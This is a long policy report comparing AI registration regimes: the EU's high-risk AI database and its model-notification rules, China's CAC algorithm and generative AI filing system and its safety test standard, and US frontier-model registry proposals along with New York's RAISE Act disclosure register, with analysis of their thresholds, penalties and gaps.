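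| Public body using a high-risk system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of its impact assessments | Contact details, link to the provider's entry |

A provider must first prove its identity, with documents that vary by country, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This should keep out impostors, but it doesn't show whether the description of the system is true. The declaration of conformity is the provider's own statement that it has followed the rules. Only biometric systems need a certificate from an outside body. Providers must register before launch, as under China's filing rules, but Article 49 does not require an official to approve the entry.

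Providers and public bodies must keep their entries up to date, but Annex VIII sets no deadline for changes. ClinicalTrials.gov publishes earlier versions of its trial entries, but these provisions do not require the Commission to do the same for AI systems. A reader could see that a provider had recalled a system but not why, since reports of serious incidents go to the authorities separately.

### Police, migration and border systems

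Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the closed section. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes the systems in it as "security-relevant". The section is presumably closed because suspects or smugglers could learn from a public entry which tools the authorities use and how to evade them.

That is a reason to hide entries from the public, but it doesn't explain why supervisors should get shorter entries too. The result can be a missing impact assessment, as with the British police forces that never added the one they had promised to the national register. The EU rules would require a city council to enter summaries of its assessments before using a high-risk system, but would not require this of a police force, even in the closed section. *Annex II*, from the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, marks the fields that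 police and border authorities can leave out.

Supervisors can still ask for the missing documents. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request them through the authorities that supervise AI products, but they need to know what to ask for. The Commission could publish the number of closed entries without revealing anything about any particular system, though Article 71 does not require this.

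### The separate list of powerful models

The database covers AI systems and is separate from the act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. A model is a component, such as the one that generates a chatbot's answers, while a system is the finished product, with an interface and whatever else it needs. A small recruitment tool belongs in the database because of what people use it for, and a general-purpose model's size alone does not qualify it for inclusion.

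Article 52 instead requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to notify the Commission. The act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify within two weeks of passing this threshold or knowing that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large training run, since they have to plan their computing capacity anyway. The notification may therefore arrive well before the model is ready to sell. A developer can submit evidence that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its developer has not notified it.

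The Commission counts all versions that a developer builds from the same large initial training run as one model, even if they are sold under different names. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Under these rules, developers don't have to submit a new notification for every release, but one notification may cover versions with quite different abilities.

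Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline, and it is unclear whether the list exists. The Commission didn't mention a published list when it described the enforcement powers it would gain in August 2026, though it did mention notifications and technical discussions with developers. Its long set of questions and answers on the act doesn't mention one either, but the list may still exist.

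A public list of models would be useful even if it contained only their names, because researchers who estimate how much computing power went into models could point out any that were missing. Without the list, only the Commission can tell whether a developer has notified it.

### Postponed rules and a prototype

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed most of them. They now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

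The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the act's chapter on high-risk systems. The duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2, 2026. But Section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk. Until that test applies, a provider can reasonably argue that it has nothing to register, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

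The database was still a prototype in August 2026. Its website carried the label "POC", for proof of concept, although it also described the database as official. The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* listed 23 systems and its *Deployments* page listed 22 uses of them, but these look like test data. One provider was called "High Risk Test CY" and one user "Demo Deployer", and the Hague police were listed as using a tool for education and vocational training. The entries therefore can't be used to estimate how many companies will register.

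Many systems will be missing from the database even after December 2027. The act generally covers a system already on the market by then only if its provider later changes the design significantly. This exception also applies to new copies of an unchanged system. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without registering it. The exception may not last long for software that companies update all the time, though they will have a reason to call their updates minor. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

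The British register of public-sector algorithms stayed very small while registration was voluntary, so few banks and employers seem likely to register voluntarily in the EU database. Uptake will be even harder to measure than in Britain, because the EU database also covers private suppliers. The Commission's questions and answers cite an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the act, but no one can work out how many entries to expect from that without knowing the total number of systems.

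### Systems that providers exempt themselves

A system with an Annex III use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work before a person takes over. The provider makes this judgement itself. It must write an assessment before launch and show it to the authorities on request, but doesn't have to publish it. The act requires no public record of the decision other than the entry in the database.

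In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. The draft text in Fernández Hernández (2025), *Modificacion del RIA*, called it "a disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that pose no significant risk. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that removing the requirement would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

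The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored the registration duty but simplified the form, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep registration in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), but warns that the shorter form will make it hard to track AI across the EU.

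The Commission's argument rests on the assumption that the provider has judged the risk correctly, which is what outsiders would want to check. Providers have good reason to decide that their systems are exempt, since an exemption frees them from the requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An authority can demand the written assessment, but it may never learn that the assessment exists if the system isn't registered.

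Filing also seems to take modest effort. Three of the seven remaining fields are for contact details, and the provider has to assess the system anyway. A small company with a single exempt tool would notice the work of proving its identity and keeping the entry current, but complying with the high-risk rules would take much more. A short summary of the existing assessment would have added little work.

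The missing summary matters more to readers. Suppose a company sells software that puts job applications into a standard format for recruiters. The entry could show that the company considers this a preparatory task, but the company would not have to explain there whether the software leaves out anything a recruiter might want to know, such as the reason for a career gap. A journalist or trade union would have to ask the company, which could refuse to answer.

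Some providers may also avoid the form by arguing that their tool is not among the Annex III uses. They then have no duty to register, and nobody outside the company can see that it considered the question.

### Who would notice a missing entry

National market surveillance authorities, which supervise products on sale in their countries, enforce most of these rules. Article 80 lets them use the database to choose which self-exempted systems to check. If they find that a system is high-risk after all, the provider must make it comply with the act. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake therefore gets a chance to correct it, unlike a data broker that files a wrong entry in California.

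The database can't directly help an authority find a system that is missing from it. The authority would need another lead, such as a complaint, an advertisement or a tip from a competitor. Public bodies are more likely to notice a missing entry, because when they register their use of a high-risk system they must give the web address of the provider's entry. A company that sells to city governments therefore has customers who need it to register, unlike one that sells only to private employers.

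Under Article 83, a provider that has failed to register a high-risk system first gets time to do so. If it still does not register, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales of the system, or have it recalled or withdrawn, which could be worse than a fine for a company with one main product.

Providers can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching their main duties, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. The list of those duties, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, includes registering high-risk systems but not the separate duty to register self-exempted ones. Each country can set its own penalties for other breaches, so the penalty for failing to register a self-exempted system may depend on the country where the provider is caught. EU institutions have a different supervisor and a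 lower maximum fine of €750,000 for most breaches, according to *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*.

The omnibus closed this gap for some large companies. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can impose fines up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling for breaking any applicable provision of the act. A developer that built a recruitment tool on its own model could therefore face such a fine for not registering its exemption, while a competitor using someone else's model might face a much smaller one under national law.

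## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI

Unlike the EU's database, China's filing system lets officials hold back a generative AI service until its answers satisfy them. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, reports that 1,245 services had been accepted by October 31, 2026. The system is probably the world's largest working registry of AI services.

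### Three procedures with similar names

China has no comprehensive AI law, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one has been in the government's legislative plans since 2023. The filing duties come from separate regulations, which created three procedures.

China's algorithm filing requirement began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. A company must file within ten working days of starting the service, so the filing is a notice after launch rather than a request for permission. In January 2023, China extended the requirement to software that generates text, images or sound.

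The generative AI filing rests on the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and make the same algorithm filing as before. This changed little on paper, but in practice the CAC added a second, much stricter procedure, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise that draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers. Public chatbots and image generators generally go through both procedures.

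An app that merely calls a model someone else has already filed needs only registration with a local CAC office. This would apply to a travel company that adds a filed chatbot to its booking app.

The rules cover services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation", but define neither term. Pi and colleagues find that in practice the rules cover all AI services open to the public in China, including foreign ones.

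Scholars have disagreed about whether the generative AI filing is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. The lawyers it interviewed contradicted each other on details, but many of its sources confirmed that the authorities test models repeatedly before release. Pi and colleagues also call the system pre-market approval and point out that the consultations and tests at local offices have no explicit legal basis. A company that thinks an official is being unreasonable may therefore struggle to identify a rule the official has broken.

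### From self-assessment to filing number

A typical generative AI filing goes roughly like this:

1. The company makes the ordinary algorithm filing online. It names the person responsible and describes the product, the data and how the model works.
2. It tests its own model and writes a security self-assessment. It attaches its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
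3. It gives the provincial office of the CAC accounts for trying out the model. If the answers are not good enough, the company adjusts the model and the office tests it again.
4. The national CAC completes the filing and publishes the service's name and filing number.
5. The company displays the model's name and number prominently in the app or on its product page.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about step 3. Some said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that the offices only forward the documents to Beijing. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC hires outside testers.

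### What the tests cover

The test questions follow a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for the filing. The standard names 31 risks, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company must write at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum for each risk.

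| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

The core values group includes subverting state power and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism, violence and pornography, which many other countries restrict too. Political content makes up a minority of the risks in the standard. Officials may give it more weight in their own tests, whose content is secret. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to come first.

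At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, an online guide to the standard, the assessment uses 1,000 questions for this test. It also includes 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

A model that declined every awkward question would do well on those tests, so the company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics.

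The standard also bars companies from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard. Their involvement probably made it more practical, but it also gave companies a say in the requirements they must meet. Each company also writes its own question bank, so the rigour of the process depends heavily on how hard officials test afterwards.

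### How many services have filed

Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the total number of filings at the end of 2024 and the number added that year. The 2023 figure is the difference between them. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

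| Date | Services filed nationally | Added since previous row | Apps registered locally | Added since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | | | |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 238 | 105 | |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 446 | 435 | 330 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 497 | 955 | 520 |

There were more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The totals are cumulative and may include services that have since closed.

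Filing seems common among well-known companies, which could hardly run a popular chatbot in China unnoticed. The rate among other developers is harder to judge. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the news outlet 36kr that China had 305 models in May 2024 and that developers had filed about 45% of them. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. Excluding these would raise the share to 56% at most.

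The older algorithm list held 5,822 entries in November 2025, and Pi and colleagues classify 67% of them, about 3,900, as generative AI services for end users. By the end of 2025, only 1,183 services and apps had completed the generative AI filing or the local registration. Some of the gap surely has an innocent explanation, because a company can list several algorithms for one product and the authorities do not require the second step for every product. But the gap is large enough that some public services may have stopped after the easier algorithm filing.

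Local registration also looks uneven. Beijing had registered 147 apps by January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Guangdong, the home of Tencent and Huawei, had registered only 47 by late April, according to a headline on the business news site Yicai. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) reports Shanghai's total of 211 in August. Local offices may well apply the registration duty differently.

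### App stores and enforcement campaigns

A company that skips the filing may be unable to launch its service or may have to withdraw it. The company can also be fined, and in extreme cases the people responsible can face criminal charges. App stores do much of the everyday checking. Pi and colleagues report that some have removed apps that broke the rules and now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new one. Like medical journals, the stores make this check when they have something the applicant badly wants. A service that runs only as a website avoids this check, so regulators have to find it some other way.

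In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI applications, and failure to file was among its first targets. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that in the first phase the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and had more than 1,300 AI goods taken off sale. Huawei added a special check of filings and content labels to its app store.

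The second phase focused on harmful content, such as faked disasters and impersonations. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), the authorities dealt with more than 2,400 additional websites and apps. Services that refused to correct their faults faced warnings, fines, removal or closure, which suggests that most got a chance to correct them first.

The regulator released these numbers through the state news agency, which does not break them down by offence, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing and how many had other violations, such as unlabelled AI-generated pictures.

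Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that local offices registered 68 apps in May and June. Based on later totals, they registered 133 in July and August and 224 in September and October. Companies may have been launching more apps, but the campaign and the new app store check probably brought in some that had been ignoring the rule. National filings rose only slightly over the same six months (120, 124 and 133). Perhaps most developers of large models had already filed, or officials can't review many more.

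### What outsiders can read

For each algorithm, the public can see its name and category, the company, the product, the purpose and the filing number. The CAC keeps the self-assessment and the technical details private. It releases the entries in batches as Word documents and has no searchable website for them, so researchers have to combine the files by hand.

Even these sparse entries can be useful. DeepSeek first appeared on the algorithm list in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. However, readers could not have told from the published fields how capable that model would be.

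The CAC does not publish failed filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. Without a count of failed attempts, outsiders can't work out how strict the tests are. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify submissions, and doubt whether the officials have the capacity to check them fully.

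Users and app stores can use the displayed number to confirm that a service is on the list, and comparing company names should expose a copied number. The number doesn't show that the current model is the one officials tested. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and under the national standard they should repeat their own safety assessment after important updates. Bit Wise found that regulators also seem to stay in touch with companies after launch.

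### Delay and cost for small companies

The CAC publishes no waiting times. Bit Wise reports that some companies may repeat testing and adjustment for a long time, and one lawyer said in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up. The agency was considering limiting the strict procedure to high-risk models. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing and lower its cost.

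The minimums of 2,000 questions and 10,000 keywords apply to every company, so they burden small companies most. Local registration lets a company avoid much of this work but makes it dependent on a larger company's model. Other companies may sell only to businesses, or launch abroad while they wait.

Some local governments pay companies to register. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm. Of the 3,787 organisations on the algorithm list, 76% have a single entry, so small companies can evidently complete the easier filing. The subsidies also give them a reason to register algorithms that hardly anyone uses, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the industry's size.

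### Severe risks, downloads and internal use

None of the 31 risks specifically covers a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or one that escapes its developer's control. An examiner might fit some of these under national security or terrorism. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that China's measures mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes, but set important precedents. Chinese officials can already test a public model before release and block it. They could add dangerous capabilities to those tests without creating a new registry, though they would need new questions and expert examiners.

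It would also take a different pass mark. The 90% applies to the whole sample. A risk with 20 questions makes up only 1% of a bank of 2,000, so a model could get all 20 wrong and still pass easily. That may be tolerable for breaches of business ethics, but not for instructions for making a pathogen. CSET doubts whether even the standard's existing stricter measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies compete and change their models.

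The filing duty applies to services for the public in mainland China, so it only partly covers downloadable models. A company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model has to file or register. Someone who runs the same model on a home computer does not, because they offer no service, and the rules do not apply to people abroad. The standard does cover models that run on a phone, three of which completed the filing in September and October 2026. Their makers must build in keyword checks and safety logs, and send updates whenever the phone is online. These requirements work because the maker controls the software, but a person who has downloaded the bare model can leave out all of these measures.

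*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the Interim Measures apply to public services but exempt research and use inside a company. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and let it write code or run experiments for months before any official tried it. If the model were stolen or caused damage during that time, the filing would come too late to prevent it.

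## Registries of frontier models and their developers

The United States has no national filing system like China's, although scholars have been proposing a registry of the most powerful models since 2023. New York opened the first state register in November 2026, but it lists companies rather than their models.

### A registry of large models

Hadfield and colleagues published their proposal in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They wanted the threshold for registration set near or slightly above GPT-4's capabilities, so that it would mainly affect the next generation of models. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence, but would not hand over the model or the data files. A secure office in an existing department, such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, could run the registry at first.

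Some proponents of registration expected that most people who registered would mean no harm. They thought registration would still help, because a developer that evaded such a light requirement would deserve a closer look. But officials would first have to find that developer by other means.

A developer that filed deceptive information would at least lose its model's registration. Because using an unregistered model would be illegal, the developer could no longer lawfully sell it, which most developers would fear more than a fine.

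In September 2024 McKernon and colleagues, who included Hadfield, turned the idea into a detailed design. A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- Training used at least 10^26 operations.
- The training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
- The model uses at least 10^12 parameters, the numbers set during training, each time it runs.
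- Training used at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has been shown to make such work easier.

The thresholds are meant to exclude every model released before 2024. The last is a thousand times lower than the first because a specialised model can be dangerous even if it can do little outside its specialty.

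The registry would collect much more than a name and address, but it would omit several things a safety regulator might want.

| Subject | What the developer would file | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, emergency contact | Major clients, revenue from the model |
| Training | Operations used, model size, amount, type and source of data, general design | The data itself |
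| Hardware | Total computing capacity, any cloud provider | Locations and detailed equipment lists |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests it ran | Any particular test |
| Use | Main purposes and known alternative uses | A complete account of possible uses |
| After release | What it monitors and what triggers a response | Live access for officials |

McKernon and colleagues did not want to require particular safety tests because they considered the science of testing too immature. This seems reasonable for 2024, but a developer that ran no tests for dangerous capabilities would then have no alarming results to report.

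### What the design borrows from other industries

Much of the design comes from registries of medicines, chemicals and nuclear materials. For example, the FDA lets a company register several strengths of the same drug together. McKernon and colleagues would similarly let developers group related models into a family and describe only the most capable members in full. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous most capable one by 20% in size, training compute or training data. After two years, developers would have to register any new version in a new family.

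The 20% rule has a weakness if developers measure each version against the one just before it. Four successive versions, each trained with 19% more compute than the last, would double the total without requiring a full entry:

1.19^4 ≈ 2.01

Comparing each version with the last full entry would fix this. The twice-yearly updates would also catch some of the growth.

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model only before its public release, so their registry, like China's filing system, would miss internal use. Other industries involve regulators earlier. American manufacturers must register a pesticide before they make it, and nuclear regulators review a plant from the design stage. Earlier filings for AI models would be less reliable, since a developer does not yet know what the model can do, and many experimental models are never released. McKernon and colleagues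 accept that someone could steal a model or lose control of it before release, and they want governments to look at earlier stages in the long term.

They preferred fines set as a percentage of turnover, because a fixed sum that could ruin an academic team might be trivial for a large company. Their examples include the $2.3 billion Pfizer paid in 2009 over its promotion of drugs for unapproved uses, about 4.6% of its annual turnover, and a European privacy fine for Meta of about 2% of its turnover.

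### The federal order of 2023

The US government briefly had something close to a confidential registry. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also had to report how they protected the models and the results of tests that tried to make the models misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering the following six months. McKernon and colleagues found that no existing model had crossed the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

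### New York's register of companies

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended act closely follows California's law on frontier models but adds a register.

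The register comes from section 1428, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out in full. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The statement must contain:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under;
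- its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- its principal owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer official inquiries.

A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many large companies have no such owner, so they may list no one. The register will therefore show much more about who owns private AI companies than about who owns public ones.

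Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model gets a new owner. The required information does not include the names of models. A company with one filing can release any number of models without adding an entry, so a customer who looks up the company will learn that it has registered, but not whether it trained a given model with 10^24 operations or 10^27.

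The register will be public, except for the contacts. The act requires the state to publish a list of the companies that have filed but doesn't make clear whether the list must include their owners.

New York requires registration earlier than McKernon and colleagues propose. The ban covers developing a model as well as releasing it, and the act counts a company as a frontier developer once it begins a training run in which it intends to use enough compute. A large company must therefore register before it trains such a model in New York, even if it never plans to sell it. However, registering early gives officials only a name, an address and a phone number.

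New York's Department of Financial Services runs the register through a new office called DIGIT. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the portal opened on November 10. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), so its staff still seems to be small.

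It is not yet clear which companies have registered. EconoTimes named none in its report a week after the portal opened, and companies have little reason to file before the deadline. The list will probably be short, since few companies have both revenue above $500 million and a training run above 10^26 operations.

### The price of not registering

A company that operates without a filing risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is five times what California charges a data broker for registering late. The smallest company that the rule covers has just over $500 million in annual revenue. A full year of fines would cost it:

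$1,000 × 365 = $365,000

$365,000 / $500,000,000 = 0.073%

That is the highest possible share, since every covered company earns more. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine would be less than 0.004%. The same daily rate applies while a company fails to correct false information. The office can impose the fine only after notice and a hearing.

Under the act, a company that doesn't register owes its share of the system's running costs in addition to the fine. Without this rule, a company might save money by not registering, because the fine may be smaller than the fee. Registered companies have to cover all the running costs between them, so if the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies shared this equally, each would owe $500,000.

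Section 1427 of the act, which the New York State Senate publishes in full, sets much larger penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the act requires. The act requires a disclosure statement, and filing it with the state presumably counts as transmitting it, so a large developer that fails to file could face these penalties. It could also face the daily fine, which is "in addition to any other penalty".

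A company's lawyers could answer that the act uses "file" for the disclosure statement and "transmit" for other documents, such as summaries of risk assessments, and that the legislature was unlikely to set a special fine of $1,000 a day for a breach that already carried a $1 million penalty. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, given the "in addition" clause, but no court has decided the question. The higher penalties would still be at most 0.2% and 0.6% of a covered company's revenue, though they would grow if a court counted a long failure to file as several violations.

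A court order to stop operating would hurt a developer far more than any of these fines. Section 1428 bans unregistered operation, and New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to halt repeated illegal conduct by a business. The RAISE Act leaves remedies under other laws in place, so the attorney general could probably use the Executive Law to seek such an order.

Well-known developers will most likely register. Their absence from a short public list would be obvious, and their customers and investors would ask why they were breaking the law to avoid a simple form. Near-certain detection may therefore make up for a small fine. This doesn't apply to a company that nobody realises has crossed the compute threshold.

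Unlike the two scholarly proposals, New York's RAISE Act leaves customers free to buy from developers that are not on the list, so customers don't have to check it before they buy.

### Powerful models below the threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations looked high in 2023, but developers have since learned to train more capable models with less computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. New York's definition of a frontier model excludes these models.

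The gap could widen quickly. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^26 operations with far fewer:

10^26 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

This is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The largest new models may still exceed both thresholds, since companies also keep buying more chips, and Kaplan considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a model smaller than the year's largest can still be dangerous.

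New York counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so a developer can't stop the count after the initial training run. The definition doesn't clearly include the computing that went into a separate, larger model whose answers the developer uses to teach a smaller one. The smaller model might stay below 10^26 operations while gaining much of the larger one's ability.

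Outsiders also can't easily tell which models qualify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A researcher who relied on such an estimate might accuse a company of failing to register when it had no duty to. The disclosure statement, as section 1428 describes it, also doesn't include the amount of compute, which is the most important number, although a company that gave a false address would break the rule. The office could require companies to report compute without a new law, because they must include whatever information it requires.

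### Duties of companies and duties for models

If Anthropic has even one model above the compute threshold that it still develops, deploys or operates in New York, it must register, regardless of its low-compute models. Most of the act's other duties apply only to the qualifying models.

| Duty under the RAISE Act | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement and share costs | Large frontier developers | The company |
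| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Its frontier models |
| Publish a report at release | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Frontier models used internally |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Incidents involving frontier models |

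Suppose a company has one model trained with more than 10^26 operations and five trained with fewer. The company appears on the state's list, but it could release the other five models without a framework or a risk report, even though a customer might reasonably assume that the safety rules cover all six. If the company retired the large model and trained no others like it, it could also let its registration lapse.

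The revenue test leaves a different gap, because a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold very little can train a frontier model without registering or publishing a safety framework. It would still have to publish a basic report when it releases the model and report incidents.

### Other ways to choose who must register

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating large AI companies themselves, as governments already do with banks and insurers. Regulatory triggers based on a model's features go out of date quickly, and even a regulator with the power to update them may struggle to do so well. A company is easier to define and doesn't change with every release.

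LawAI, a legal research group, still considers compute an excellent initial filter, preferably combined with capability tests. It proposes judging a definition of "frontier model" by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is and how easily it can be changed, though no definition based on a single measure does well on all four.

Revenue is clearly defined and accountants already measure it, but it tracks risk poorly, since a company can earn a lot from harmless products and a dangerous start-up can earn nothing. A threshold based on spending on AI research and computing would cover that start-up, as well as a company that trains several efficient models instead of one huge one. However, companies could dispute what counts as AI research or move costs to a partner.

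Capability is the registration criterion closest to what people fear. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Commission can already designate a model that falls below its compute threshold. But good capability tests are hard to write, and the developer usually controls the testing conditions. A duty to register before training also can't depend on test results that exist only afterwards.

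It therefore makes sense to use spending or revenue to decide which companies must register, and capability to decide what they must disclose about each model. Compute could remain as a warning sign, since a developer knows roughly in advance how much it will use. New York requires registration only when both compute and revenue are high, so a developer below either threshold is exempt. McKernon and colleagues would include any model that passed at least one of their thresholds, which would make registration harder to avoid but require more filings.

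Someone has to keep the trigger for registration current, whatever it is. LawAI recommends regular reviews and a capable official body with the power and information to make changes. New York's office must include any recommended changes to the act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028, but the compute threshold is written into the statute. The office can ask registered companies for more information, but the legislature would probably have to change the law to cover companies that the definition excludes.

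### Objections to registering developers

The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would accept any complete and truthful filing, whereas under a licensing scheme officials decide who may carry out an activity. Section 1428 likewise gives New York's office no safety standard to apply before it accepts a filing. Some developers will still suspect that registration is a form of licensing. McKernon and colleagues evidently expected this, because they deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation.

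The suspicion has some basis, though. McKernon and colleagues list licensing, access restrictions and pauses in development among the measures that a registry could later support. Chinese officials turned a filing duty into an approval process largely through the way they applied it, and New York's office has broad power to decide what information a filing must contain. A clause requiring the office to accept complete filings within a set time would reassure developers without weakening the register.

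A more practical worry is that every state will write its own rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on frontier AI, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed New York's decision to follow California for this reason. Listing owners and contacts on a second form would cost a large company very little. Conflicting definitions of a frontier model or of an acceptable safety framework would be much more expensive, but registration would not create or resolve those conflicts. States could reduce duplication by accepting each other's filings, as McKernon and colleagues recommend for countries.

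The federal government might get the state laws removed. CSIS reports that the government has opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI. The law firm Davis Polk (2026), in its summary of the RAISE Act, cites a White House order of December 2025 against state laws that obstruct national AI policy. An executive order alone can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override the act, and the government could challenge it in court. If either succeeded, companies would have done work to comply with rules that no longer applied, though a two-page form takes much less work than a safety framework.

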